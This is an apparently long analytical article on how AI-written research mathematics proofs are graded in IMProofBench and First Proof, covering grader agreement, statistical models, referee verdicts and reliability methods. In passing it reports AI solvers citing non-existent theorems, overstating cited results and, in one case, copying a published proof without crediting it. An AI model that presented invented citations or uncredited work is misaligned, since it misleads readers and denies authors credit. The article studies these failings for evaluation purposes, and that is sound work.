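The study probably covered 18 problems. The current version of the paper reports 43, but it also reports high overall agreement on 50.0% of the problems, moderate agreement on 44.4% and low agreement on 5.6%. Those percentages match 9, 8 and 1 out of 18, and they can't come from 43. With 18 problems, the 144 comparisons average eight per problem. If the comparisons were independent, the 56.2% would have a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If results on the same problem had a correlation of 0.2, the 144 comparisons would be equivalent to only about 60 independent ones, and the margin would be nearly 13 points.

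### Errors and achievements

The graders also filled in the eight yes-or-no marks, four for achievements and four for errors.

| Category | What the grader decides | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct end result | Whether the final answer is right | 93.7% |
| Problem understanding | Whether the solver identified what to prove or calculate | 81.5% |
| Useful progress | Whether the answer would help someone learning the topic | 75.9% |
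| Hallucinated facts | Whether the solver cited theorems, papers or results that don't exist | 74.4% |
| Conceptual error | Whether the solver fundamentally misunderstood a concept | 74.0% |
| Calculation error | Whether the arithmetic or algebra is wrong | 70.4% |
| Mathematical insight | Whether the solver showed creativity or a new approach | 68.9% |
| Incorrect logic | Whether a step is flawed or invalid | 66.7% |

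Graders can usually check an end result against a known answer. To judge whether the logic is sound, they have to read the whole proof, notice any questionable step and decide whether it is an error or an acceptable omission. Judgments of insight depend partly on the grader's experience, because an approach that seems new to one mathematician may be routine to another. A calculation error is a matter of fact once found, so disagreement about it probably comes more from graders missing it or classifying it differently.

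The error categories also overlap. On the graph problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly calculated N₂, N₃ and N₄, then concluded that N_g was a quadratic polynomial in *g*. Three values can't support that conclusion, because some polynomial of degree at most 2 passes through any three points. One grader might mark this as incorrect logic and another as a conceptual error, so they would disagree in two categories even though both had noticed the same mistake.

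The agreement percentages are hard to compare because chance agreement depends on how often graders mark each error. If two graders each marked conceptual errors in 15% of answers, they would agree 74.5% of the time by chance, slightly more than the observed 74.0%. If they each marked 30%, chance agreement would be 58% and kappa about 0.38. For incorrect logic, marking rates of 40% would give a kappa of about 0.31. Without the actual marking rates, the percentages don't show that graders are less reliable about logic than about concepts.

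Graders could also answer "not sure". Most of the percentages in the table don't correspond to a whole number of comparisons out of 144, so the calculation must have left some out, perhaps those with a "not sure". In that case the true level of agreement is lower than reported, because graders would have skipped the answers they found hardest to classify.

On the grading form, the mark for useful progress records whether the answer would help someone who is learning the topic. In their results, however, Schmitt and colleagues interpret it as help for expert mathematicians, which they say GPT-5.4 offered in about 60% of its attempts. A clear account of known material could help a student but not an expert.

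### Whether authors are better graders

Schmitt and colleagues looked at the disagreements and found that the second grader sometimes didn't know that a result the solver cited existed and applied, and so marked a correct solution wrong. They expect this to happen much less with the actual graders, who know their own problems better.

This is plausible. Mistakes in models' answers are often contained in a single confident claim, for example that a "well-known result" implies the key step. A specialist is more likely to know whether the result exists and whether its conditions hold, and so should be less likely to accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

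How much this would raise agreement depends on how many disagreements it explains, and IMProofBench says only "sometimes". If it explained a third of the 63 pairs with different grades, removing those disagreements would raise exact agreement from 56% to 71% and leave 42 pairs unexplained.

Problem authors also don't always know the relevant mathematics. One wrote that they had not been familiar with the models' correct solution, "even though it is relatively fundamental". Of the 77 problems, 23 are described as open research questions, and their authors may have no complete solution to compare with the answer. A direct test would compare each author's grades with those of a second specialist who had access to the results that the solver cited.

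Even if every author caught every error, some could still grade more strictly than others. Since authors normally grade only their own problems, readers can't tell from a low score whether the problem is hard or its author is strict.

An author's strictness matters less for comparing solvers than for the scores themselves. When the same author grades every answer to a problem, strictness affects all the solvers, much as the severity term cancels when a grader compares two scripts. But the share of problems a solver has completely solved depends directly on what the authors accept as complete.

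Schmitt and colleagues plan to compare more expert grades on the same problems. They also plan to have AI systems screen answers before the problem authors read them. Screening could help the authors find errors but could also influence their grades. The AI-written summaries in the Open Proof Corpus carried the same risk.

### Final answers and progress grades

Many problems come with follow-up questions that have short answers. A program grades these answers, and an organiser checks the results. On the 45 problems with both follow-up scores and human grades, the two had a correlation of 0.51, so in a linear fit one would explain about a quarter of the variation in the other.

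The answers to the follow-up questions for the graph problem are N₃ = 9, N₈ = 114 and N₁₀₀₀₀ = 111,198,615,276. Gemini 2.5 Pro got credit for N₃ despite its false claim about the general formula. The quadratic through its three correct values gives 119 for N₈ instead of 114. A correct formula with a sum of *g* − 2 terms would give all three answers when evaluated on a computer, although the author wouldn't consider it a closed formula.

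In their original plan, Schmitt and colleagues wanted follow-up questions that a solver could answer fully if and only if it had solved the main problem. N₁₀₀₀₀ comes close to this because listing all the graphs would be impractical, but a solver can find the nine graphs for N₃ without any formula. Solvers also get up to 100,000 more tokens for each follow-up question and can keep using the software, so they may find the number after failing to find the proof. Another example in the plan has four yes-or-no questions about whether a claim holds for different classes of groups, and a solver could get half of them right on average by guessing.

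A final-answer score therefore measures whether the solver can obtain particular consequences of the solution, while the progress grade measures how much of the solution the problem's author thinks the solver has established. A solver may get the final answer wrong because of a slip at the end of a nearly complete proof and still receive a progress grade of 2.

Inconsistent grading also lowers the correlation. If 60% of the variance in the progress grades reflected real differences in quality and the rest was grading error, the correlation with perfectly reliable grades would be 0.51 / √0.6, or about 0.66. So the gap between 0.51 and 1 doesn't measure how often solvers reach correct answers by bad arguments.

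Schmitt and colleagues conclude that final answers are a useful proxy for a model's ability. They may well be, since averages over many problems can agree much better than scores on single problems. But the absolute scores give very different impressions. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the follow-up questions for these 45 problems, but completely solved only an estimated 49% of all the problems.

### How a statistical model fills in missing grades

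The 49% is an estimate because some grades are missing. Problem authors don't always have time to grade new models, and the organisers don't rerun old models on new problems. A simple average of the available grades could favour a solver whose graded answers happened to be on easier problems.

Schmitt and colleagues therefore use a *partial credit model*, a type of *item response model*. Such models estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from the same set of scores. The probability that solver *m* gets grade *k* on problem *q* is

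Pr(X_mq = *k*) ∝ exp( Σₛ₌₁ᵏ (θ_m − b_q − τ_m,s) )

Here θ_m is the solver's ability, b_q is the problem's difficulty, and τ_m,s is a threshold for moving from grade *s* − 1 to grade *s*. The sum is empty for a grade of 0, and ∝ means equal up to a constant factor, chosen so that the four probabilities add up to 1. The odds of getting *k* rather than *k* − 1 are therefore exp(θ_m − b_q − τ_m,k). The fitted values are the ones that make the observed grades most probable.

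Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 for a grade of 1 over 0, 2 to 1 for 2 over 1, and 1 to 2 for 3 over 2. The four grades then have relative weights of 1, 4, 8 and 4, which add up to 17. If the real grade is missing, the model fills in

(0 × 1 + 1 × 4 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 4) / 17 = 1.88

The answer also counts as 4/17, or 24%, of a complete solution. If a harder problem halved all three odds, the weights would be 1, 2, 2 and ½, and the expected grade would fall to 1.36.

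The formula has no term for the grader. An author strict enough to halve all three odds would give the same grades as those for the harder problem, and the model's difficulty estimate would include that strictness. This does no harm when the model is used to estimate a missing grade, because the same author would have given that grade.

A more serious limitation is that the thresholds depend on the solver but not on the problem. Some authors may readily give a 2 but hardly ever a 3, and the formula can't represent that habit, so it would tend to predict too many complete solutions for their problems. Adding a term for each grader wouldn't be enough, because with one grader per problem, the author's strictness can't be separated from the problem's difficulty. Separating them would require several people to grade the same answers.

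The method also assumes that solvers would have done about as well on the ungraded answers as their other grades suggest. Authors can mark an answer as "given up" if they can't evaluate it. If the model treats such an answer as missing, it fills in a typical grade for what may have been an incomprehensible proof.

Schmitt and colleagues estimate confidence intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means repeating the calculation on many randomly resampled versions of the data. Redrawing only the filled-in grades would leave any error in the real grades out of the intervals. Resampling whole problems would capture some of that error, because inconsistent grading makes a solver's results vary more from problem to problem. Neither method would capture strictness or leniency shared by most problem authors, and neither uses the disagreement measured in the reliability study. The intervals therefore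 don't show how much the scores would change if other people graded the answers.

### GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

GPT-5.4 leads with complete solutions to an estimated 49% of the 77 problems, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 46%, a difference of between two and three problems.

The choice of problems alone could account for this. Even with no missing grades, each solver's percentage would have a standard error of nearly 6 points. Both solvers faced the same problems, so the comparison depends on the problems that only one of them solved. If there were 20 of these, and either solver was equally likely to have solved each one, one solver would lead by at least two problems 82% of the time.

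Grading adds more uncertainty. Suppose a second grader would change whether an answer counted as complete in 10% of cases, which is seven or eight answers per solver. Graders gave different progress grades in 44% of the comparisons, so this isn't a pessimistic assumption. If the changes were independent, regrading would typically shift the gap between the solvers by about 5 percentage points, which is more than the lead. The effect would be smaller if the second grader were stricter or more lenient with both solvers.

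So these results don't establish which of the two models is better at research proofs. They are much stronger evidence that both are better than Claude Opus 4.6, which completely solved an estimated 32% of the problems, about 13 problems fewer than GPT-5.4.

Newer models have since overtaken all three. First Proof (2026), a separate project that tests AI systems on research problems, reported in October that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had correctly solved seven of ten problems and that ProofCouncil, a system built by the IMProofBench team, had solved nine. These results can't be compared directly with the IMProofBench percentages because the problems and grading rules differed.

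## First Proof: AI solutions refereed like journal papers

In First Proof, research mathematicians take problems they have solved but not published and test AI systems on them. The project ran three rounds in 2026 and changed the grading each time. In February there were no official grades, only an online discussion. In June, two or three referees read each solution and recommended one of four verdicts, as they would for a journal. In October, referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution.

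### February: discussion without grades

On 5 February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, shared ten questions from their own research and gave the public about a week to answer them. They wanted proofs that met the standards of rigour and scholarship in the mathematical literature, but appointed nobody to decide which proofs did. Mathematicians discussed the solutions on a message board. To help them, the organisers published their own proofs in *First Proof Solutions and Comments*, with remarks on the best answers they had obtained from public AI systems before the release.

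OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems and at first believed its proof for Problem 2 was likely correct. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it changed that verdict to incorrect, citing the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. It still thought five other attempts had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI seems to have missed an error in its proof for Problem 2, since it changed its mind about the mathematics and not about how much detail a proof needs.

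Google DeepMind's dispute was of the opposite kind. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two versions of the company's research agent, Aletheia A and Aletheia B. At least two mathematicians assessed the solutions to each problem, and a majority judged that the better of the two versions had solved six of the ten. The experts were unanimous on five of those six. On the sixth, Problem 8, in symplectic geometry, five of seven experts accepted Aletheia B's proof and two considered it incomplete. The weakest part was a step that smooths a surface near its corners and then has to extend the smoothing along its edges.

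None of the seven said the argument contained an error, but most thought parts of it were too sketchy to publish without revisions. Feng and colleagues concluded that the experts agreed about the mathematics but differed over what "publishable after minor revisions" means.

Problem 8 also shows that a few readers can all accept a proof that divides a larger group. Three outside specialists had all accepted the proof before the deadline, and Feng and colleagues asked more people only because a mathematician inside the company had reservations. If five-sevenths of all experts would accept a proof, three experts chosen at random will all accept it about 36% of the time. The unanimous verdicts on the other problems came from two to four experts each, so some of those proofs might also have divided a larger group.

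Google's model Gemini 3 Deep Think checked the solutions before any expert read them. Its instructions defined "correct" as flawless, completely rigorous and in need of no changes. It rated both solutions to Problem 8 correct, but the experts later judged Aletheia A's inadequate. It rated Aletheia A's solution to Problem 7 fixable and revised it, but the experts found the revised solution critically flawed.

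The flaw in the proof for Problem 7 is easy to miss. The proof relies on the claim that if a symmetry σ of a space M swaps its points in pairs and leaves none fixed, then the Euler characteristic of M is even. For a space made of finitely many cells, the Euler characteristic is the number of even-dimensional cells minus the number of odd-dimensional ones. The symmetry pairs up the cells, so the Euler characteristic is even. If there are infinitely many cells, there is no finite total, and the claim needs another argument. The solver used the familiar rule without checking that M was finite in this sense.

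A judge could also have rejected this proof for the wrong reason. According to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, specialists in such problems take for granted that the groups involved are linear, meaning they can be written as groups of matrices. Not all such groups are linear, so a judge may report the missing assumption as a fatal flaw and never reach the real one. To test whether a judge based on GPT-5.4 could find the real error, the researchers first had to add the assumption to the text and cut a second argument that depended on the first.

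Experts said that the wording of Problem 5 was ambiguous, and Aletheia B had used an outdated meaning of one term. They classified its solution as a misinterpretation and didn't check whether it proved what it claimed.

The amount of text also made the solutions harder to check. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the models together solved perhaps eight problems but also produced thousands of pages of garbage. They overstated published results they cited, or made a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. To catch an overstated citation, a reader has to find the cited paper and compare its theorem with the claim. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and puts the combined number solved at "at least six". Neither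 count could be final because there were no official verdicts.

### June: four verdicts and a test for repairs

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, for which the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 referees, three for each problem. The four systems were ProofCouncil (A), a harness from UCLA (B), OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (C) and Princeton's Momus (D). A harness is software that calls a model many times and checks its work. A technical fault stopped ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6, which left 39 solutions. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked.

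The referees were to give most weight to correctness but also to comment on novelty, exposition and citations. Each recommended one of four verdicts, and an editorial board then issued a single verdict for each solution.

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that an author can readily correct | 12 |
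| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that takes significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The top two verdicts counted as passes, so the pass mark lay between minor and major revisions. For doubtful cases at this boundary that involved a mathematical error or gap, the organisers asked referees to imagine that a mathematician who knew the field would make the correction. Referees were to recommend minor revisions if they were confident enough to accept the correction without reviewing it, and major revisions otherwise.

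The false proof about groups of order *p*², which had "abelian" where it needed "cyclic", would pass this test, because any algebraist could replace the word and no referee would need to see the corrected proof. One step in a solution to Problem 2 also needed only a minor revision. A referee found it unclear but then realised that it followed at once from a formula in linear algebra textbooks.

However, an error that is easy to correct in the text can be hard to repair in the proof. In Problem 5, the solver has to show that the long-run behaviour of a randomly evolving quantity follows at most one stationary distribution. ChatGPT cited a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. Correcting the sentence takes one word, but the proof needs the stronger claim, and establishing it is the main difficulty. All three referees recommended rejection.

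The test is more definite than the standard "publishable after minor revisions". The seven experts on Aletheia's Problem 8 could have asked themselves whether they would trust a symplectic geometer to fill in the smoothing step unsupervised. They might still have disagreed, because a referee who has seen the same gap filled elsewhere will be more confident than one who has to work out a repair. The test also relies on the competence of an imagined expert, so a pass doesn't mean that the solver could have fixed the proof.

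### How often the referees agreed

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the referees' recommendations for all 39 solutions. The 100 recommendations form 83 pairs in which two referees judged the same solution. The two referees chose the same verdict in 68 pairs (82%), and kappa is about 0.73. Their verdicts were one category apart in the other 15 pairs. The referees agreed on pass or fail in 81 of the 83 pairs.

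These figures are much higher than IMProofBench's 56% exact agreement, also on four grades, partly because many of the June solutions were plainly bad. Some were described in their own text as incomplete, and others were attempts to prove a false statement. Referees agreed in 92% of the pairs for solutions that the editors rejected, but in only 69% of the pairs for solutions that passed.

The list has disagreements on nine solutions. In the table, 1A means System A's solution to Problem 1.

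| Solution | Referees' recommendations | Editors' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Flawless, minor | Minor |
| 1B | Flawless, minor, minor | Minor |
| 1C | Flawless, minor | Minor |
| 4A | Major, reject | Reject |
| 7A | Flawless, flawless, minor | Flawless |
| 7B | Minor, minor, major | Minor |
| 7C | Flawless, minor, minor | Flawless |
| 7D | Flawless, minor, minor | Minor |
| 8A | Major, major, reject | Reject |

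According to the editors' summaries, the referees of 1B and 1C all recommended minor revisions. If the summaries are right, exact agreement rises to 86%.

Both referees of 1A thought the mathematics was correct. One recommended minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand, although the written definition allows a flawless proof to have purely stylistic problems. The other found a description of the strategy misleading and possibly false but still rated the proof essentially flawless, reasoning that nothing in it depended on the description. So the referee with the more serious objection gave the higher grade. The test for repairs couldn't settle this case because it only separates minor from major revisions.

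The one disagreement about passing concerned 7B and probably also came from the writing. The referees considered the argument correct but agreed that it fell short of publication standards, since it was far too long and used "admissible" throughout without defining it. One referee recommended major revisions. The organisers had told referees that a comprehensible and correct solution should get at least minor revisions, however poor its exposition, and the editors followed that rule in their verdict.

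### How the editors settled disagreements

Solutions 7C and 7D had the same three recommendations but got different verdicts, so the editors didn't simply take the majority or the middle recommendation. Referees praised 7C's writing, and one called it one of the two solutions that read most like a mathematician's work. They complained that 7D used notation most mathematicians would call incorrect, and odd phrases such as "structurally mandates". The editors probably let exposition decide between "flawless" and "minor", which didn't change the number of passes.

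In 8A, the editors overruled two of the three referees and chose the harsher verdict. ProofCouncil's proof depends on the claim that a certain equation describes a nested family of objects called valuated matroids. The solution presents this as a known fact, but one of its citations covers only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and had some ideas for proving it, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work.

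That sounds like major revisions, defined as a flaw that takes significant work to fix. But the rejection is also defensible, because until someone proves the claim, nobody knows that the strategy works, so the proof isn't clearly salvageable. The two definitions overlap when a proof rests on a plausible statement that nobody has proved. The grade then depends heavily on whether the referee believes the statement, even though the solver has given no reason to believe it.

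Problem 10 raised a similar difficulty that is not visible in the recorded recommendations. All three referees of ChatGPT's solution recommended major revisions, but one placed it between major revisions and rejection because it cites a paper for the main technical result without any hint of how to apply it. Another chose major revisions because the rest of the strategy was coherent.

For ProofCouncil's solution to the same problem, a referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix everything. The problem's authors expected a strong doctoral student in the field to need two or three weeks to prove the theorem and write it up. The repair could therefore take much of the time needed for a complete proof, which supports the verdict of major revisions. Only two referees recorded a recommendation for this solution, and a missing recommendation, like an abstention in the Open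 Proof Corpus, removes a possible disagreement from the figures.

### Correct mathematics without credit

One grade had to cover both mathematical errors and scholarly failings, and Problem 2 shows the effect. It is a variant of a theorem, published by Richard Schwartz in 2025, that a paper Möbius band 1 unit wide must be more than √3 units long. Schwartz changed the rules for bending the paper so that AI systems would have to find a new proof or translate his, rather than simply cite his theorem.

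Three of the four systems translated Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil's solution follows his paper line by line in places, down to the labels B, T, D and H, but never cites it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a journal would probably immediately reject a paper by a human author who did this. The UCLA harness cited two older works on the subject but not Schwartz's paper. ChatGPT cited the paper only as background for another part of the proof. All three solutions got minor revisions, because a correct proof couldn't receive a lower grade.

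This rule makes sense if the purpose is to find out which theorems AI systems can prove, but it means that "minor revisions" could describe either a proof with a small gap or a correct proof that a journal would treat as plagiarism. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, a behind-the-scenes account of the round, Gilbert wrote that the proofs had to get their citations right, but the referees' instructions allowed a solution to pass without correct citations.

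Abouzaid and colleagues list missing or incorrect references in 11 of the 17 passing solutions, including two with the verdict "essentially flawless". The referees admired one of those two, ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5, for its novelty. Citation problems therefore lowered the verdict in some cases but not in others.

The published results also divide recommendations of minor revisions into those based on citations and those in which the referee flagged a mathematical error or gap. In 17 pairs, both referees recommended minor revisions for the same solution, but in nine of these the two recommendations are in different groups. So referees who chose the same verdict often disagreed about whether the mathematics needed correcting. Some of these differences may be errors that one referee missed, and others may come from how the editors classified comments. For 9B, two of the three recommendations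 are in the mathematical group, but the editors wrote in their summary that the solution contained no technical errors.

The two kinds of fault can be hard to tell apart. In its solution to Problem 2, ChatGPT credits a smooth construction to Michael Sadowsky, whose surface has only one continuous derivative. Halpern and Weaver gave the first smooth version in 1977. One referee might rightly call this a wrong reference, while another might rightly say that the cited source doesn't support the step.

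### A partial answer that passed

In Problem 3, "minor revisions" had yet another meaning. The problem concerns non-negative weights that add up to 1, each kept independently with probability *p*. The solver has to find the values of *p* for which, whatever the weights, the total weight kept is at least *p* with probability at least *p*.

Some values of *p* are easy to rule out. With two weights of 1/2 and *p* strictly between 1/2 and 1, the total reaches *p* only if both weights are kept, which has probability *p*², less than *p*. With three weights of 1/3 and *p* strictly between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two must be kept, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, again less than *p*. Proving the inequality for smaller values is the hard part. The people who posed the problem could prove it only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspect that proving it for all values up to 1/3 may be about as hard as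 settling a conjecture open for almost 40 years.

ProofCouncil ruled out the same values and proved the inequality for *p* = 1/*k* and, when *k* ≥ 6, for *p* = 2/*k*. All three referees considered the work correct and novel and recommended minor revisions. That recommendation is reasonable for real progress on a question nobody can fully answer, but the work is a partial result rather than a full solution with a few errors to correct.

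The decision affected the ranking. ProofCouncil passed on six problems, and the UCLA harness and ChatGPT passed on five each. Without Problem 3, all three would have had five. *ProofCouncil* (2026) instead leaves out Problem 6, because the system never got to answer it, and compares six passes out of nine with four for ChatGPT, which doubles the lead. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes the best result as "six or seven" out of ten. Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved Problem 6, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem.

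Researchers who later reused the problems had to make the same choice. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that its AI system, Ansatz, passed all ten problems, with nine full solutions and a partial answer to Problem 3. The Ansatz team reached these verdicts by comparing the system's conclusions with the published answers and referees' summaries, so the ten passes aren't comparable with the six that referees gave ProofCouncil.

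### Whether the referees were independent

Nature described the June referees as a jury of anonymous specialists. The referees didn't know which system had written each solution, but they weren't fully independent of the problem authors or of each other.

The problem authors suggested referees for their own problems, which helped to find people who knew the literature. For example, ChatGPT's solution to Problem 4 deduces the required result in a few lines from a theorem it attributes to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. The referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem. But mathematicians tend to suggest people they know, who may share their views about which steps are standard. The problem authors' quick opinions of the solutions also influenced whether the editors assigned two referees or three.

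One referee for Problem 2 appears to have been Schwartz, who had also set the problem. The referee complained that the solver had cited other papers and that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not". Schwartz was well placed to recognise his own argument in new notation, but he also had a personal interest in whether solvers credited him. Any resentment could have only a limited effect on the grade, because the rules didn't allow a correct proof to fail for missing citations.

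Referees graded at a two-day meeting at Harvard. They could ask each other mathematical questions only for clarification and had to reach their own judgments, but the referees of 8A debated the verdict itself. Even clarification can change grades. If one referee explains that a lemma is false, the others will usually lower their recommendations, and referees who might have disagreed will reject the proof unanimously. This makes the verdict more accurate, but it also makes the agreement rate a poor measure of how often a single referee would miss the error.

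Referees also compared solutions. One wrote, "As I wrote in my review of another, similar, AI solution" before repeating a complaint about missing citations, and a referee on Problem 7 ranked the submissions by how well they read. As in IMProofBench's study, the pairs aren't independent. All 83 come from ten small groups of referees, so the 82% agreement rate is less certain than it would be with 83 independent pairs. Schmitt and colleagues had graders work independently in their reliability study, which may explain some of the gap between the two benchmarks.

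### October: separate scores

About 30 referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October for the third round. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), they graded anonymised solutions and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and solutions scoring 0.5 or above counted as correct. Each solution had two or three referees, as in June.

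First Proof reports that nine of ProofCouncil's ten solutions were correct and seven had adequate citations. Of GPT-6 Astra's ten, seven were correct and four had adequate citations. Between one and four of GPT-6 Astra's solutions were therefore both correct and adequately cited, compared with six or seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average for exposition. Under the June system, a reader would have seen only that most of these solutions passed.

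The organisers introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. Anthropic's harness Siege declined five problems, scoring zero on each, and got three of the other five right. MerLean, from an academic team, attempted all ten problems and got four right. If every correct solution had scored 1 and every incorrect one −1, Siege would have totalled 1 and MerLean −2. A mathematician who has to check every proof might well prefer Siege, because the number of correct solutions doesn't account for the time people spend reading wrong ones.

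First Proof's chart of the results shows the average of the referees' scores for each quality. Averaging removes the editors' discretion, but it can let a single referee's view of how bad an error is decide the outcome. If two referees considered a proof entirely correct and gave it 1, and a third gave it −1, the average would be 0.33 and the proof would fail. If the third gave it −0.5 instead, the average would be exactly 0.5 and the proof would pass.

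Averages also can't show whether separate scoring reduced disagreement, because two scores of 0.5 have the same average as a 1 and a 0. First Proof has published the individual referee reports, which would allow a count like the one for June. But a change in the agreement rate would be hard to interpret, because the problems, the AI systems and the scale changed too. To isolate the effect of separate scoring, the organisers could randomly assign referees to give either a single verdict or three scores on the same solutions.

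The June cases suggest that separate scores would help with some disagreements but only expose others. The two referees of 1A agreed that the mathematics was correct, so both could have given it a high score for correctness and recorded their complaints under exposition. The three solutions to Problem 2 could have scored well for correctness and badly for attribution. But the referees of 8A would still have to decide how much a proof is worth when it rests on an unproved claim that they all believe. Referees would also have to decide whether ChatGPT's mistake about Sadowsky belongs under attribution or correctness, and two who chose differently would seem to disagree on both.

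## Reliability checks for human graders and model judges

To find out why grades differ, benchmark organisers have to collect more than one grade for the same solution. A second grade from the same person reveals only random variation. A grade from another person can also reveal differences in standards and errors that the first grader missed, but not errors that both missed.

### Checks on human graders

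In a *calibration round*, graders independently grade the same few dozen solutions before the main work begins, then compare results and agree on how to treat each kind of gap. The pilot for the Open Proof Corpus was one such round. Comparing results exposes differences in standards, where graders noticed the same omission but deducted different amounts. It is less effective at reducing missed errors, and graders who agree at first may start to apply different standards over several hundred proofs. Organisers need new solutions to measure any improvement, since the graders already know the group's verdict on the old ones.

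*Blind double marking* measures the disagreement that remains. A second grader reads a random sample of the solutions without seeing the first grade or the first grader's notes. The sample has to be random because graders choosing proofs for a second look will pick the ones they already doubt, which leaves out proofs with errors nobody noticed. If the graders agree on about 90% of 100 double-marked proofs, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Double marking a tenth of QEDBench's 1,360 solutions would take about 100 hours at the pace of the original grading.

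The size of graders' disagreements matters as well as their number. The two experts who graded olympiad proofs for Ospanov and colleagues gave the same score to 58% of them but differed by more than one point out of seven on 15%. In a later audit of 50 other solutions, two experts gave the same score slightly less often (51%) but never differed by more than a point. Someone who looked only at exact agreement might conclude that the grading had become less reliable.

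Double marking can also give a rough estimate of how many errors both graders missed, by a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose grader A finds a fatal error in 60 proofs and grader B in 50, with 40 proofs in common. A found 40 of B's 50, or 80%. If A finds 80% of all the bad proofs, there are 60 / 0.8 = 75 of them. The two graders found 70 between them, which leaves about five that neither found. The method assumes that every error is equally easy to see. Both graders tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, so the number they both missed is probably higher.

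Graders also need a way to abstain when they can't follow a proof. Abstention prevents some guesses but not errors that a confident grader overlooks, and organisers have to decide how to count the declined proofs. Suppose graders pass 57 of 100 proofs, fail 38 and decline 5. Excluding the declined proofs gives a pass rate of 60%. The rate is 57% if all five count as fails and 62% if all five count as passes, so it would fall within that range whatever verdicts better-qualified graders gave them.

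According to the conference version of QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues assigned each problem to two independent experts "whenever possible", and a third expert adjudicated disagreements. A useful record of adjudication contains both original grades, the final grade and the reason for it. Readers could use the original grades to calculate how often the experts agreed, and compare the model judges' agreement with that figure. The reasons would show whether the experts disagreed because one missed an error or because they applied different standards. An adjudicator who sees only disputed proofs will never find an error that both graders missed, so organisers could mix in some proofs on which the graders agreed, without identifying them.

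A problem's author is a poor choice for checking another grader's reliability. For *BenGER*, a benchmark of German law exams, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) collected three blind reviews of each of 45 solutions and a fourth from the task's author. They excluded the fourth from their agreement figures because the task's author knows the intended solution.

### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory* comes from research on educational testing. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, describes it as a way to divide the variance of scores among raters, tasks and occasions and then to predict how reliable other designs would be. For proofs, one can write the grade that grader *j* gives to solution *i* on occasion *t* as

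xᵢⱼₜ = μ + rᵢ + cⱼ + dᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₜ

As in the earlier formula for numerical grades, μ is the overall mean, rᵢ is the quality of the solution and cⱼ is the grader's general severity. The old noise term is now split into dᵢⱼ, the grader's settled opinion of this solution, and eᵢⱼₜ, whatever changes from one reading to the next. A full version also allows for occasions when everyone is stricter. The two terms can be separated only if graders read at least some solutions twice.

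The first step, called a *G-study*, estimates the variance of each term. The second, a *D-study*, uses the estimates to predict the reliability of an average over J graders who each read every solution T times:

relative = σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σ_d²/J + σₑ²/(JT))

absolute = σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σ_c²/J + σ_d²/J + σₑ²/(JT))

These extend the consistency and absolute-agreement versions of the intraclass correlation. The results below use invented variances of 4 for quality, 0.5 for severity, 1 for settled opinions and 0.5 for change between readings.

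| Design | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| One grader, one reading | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| One grader, two readings | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| One grader, unlimited readings | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Two graders, one reading each | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Four graders, one reading each | 0.91 | 0.89 |

In this example, two people who each read a proof once are more reliable than one person who reads it any number of times. The theory can't explain why graders' settled opinions differ, because dᵢⱼ includes both a grader's tastes and the errors that the grader consistently misses. If all the graders miss the same error, the inflated grade becomes part of rᵢ, and the bad proof is counted as a good one.

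The conditions to vary are different for model judges than for human graders. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating language learners' answers, varies the prompt, the model, and the run. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study that varies such conditions to find where the variance comes from before paying for the full evaluation.

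The theory also shows why a benchmark with a single judge can't become fully reliable by adding problems. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments of AI systems' answers to general questions, treating the system, rather than the single answer, as the thing to measure. With one judge, the relative coefficient approaches

σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₛⱼ²)

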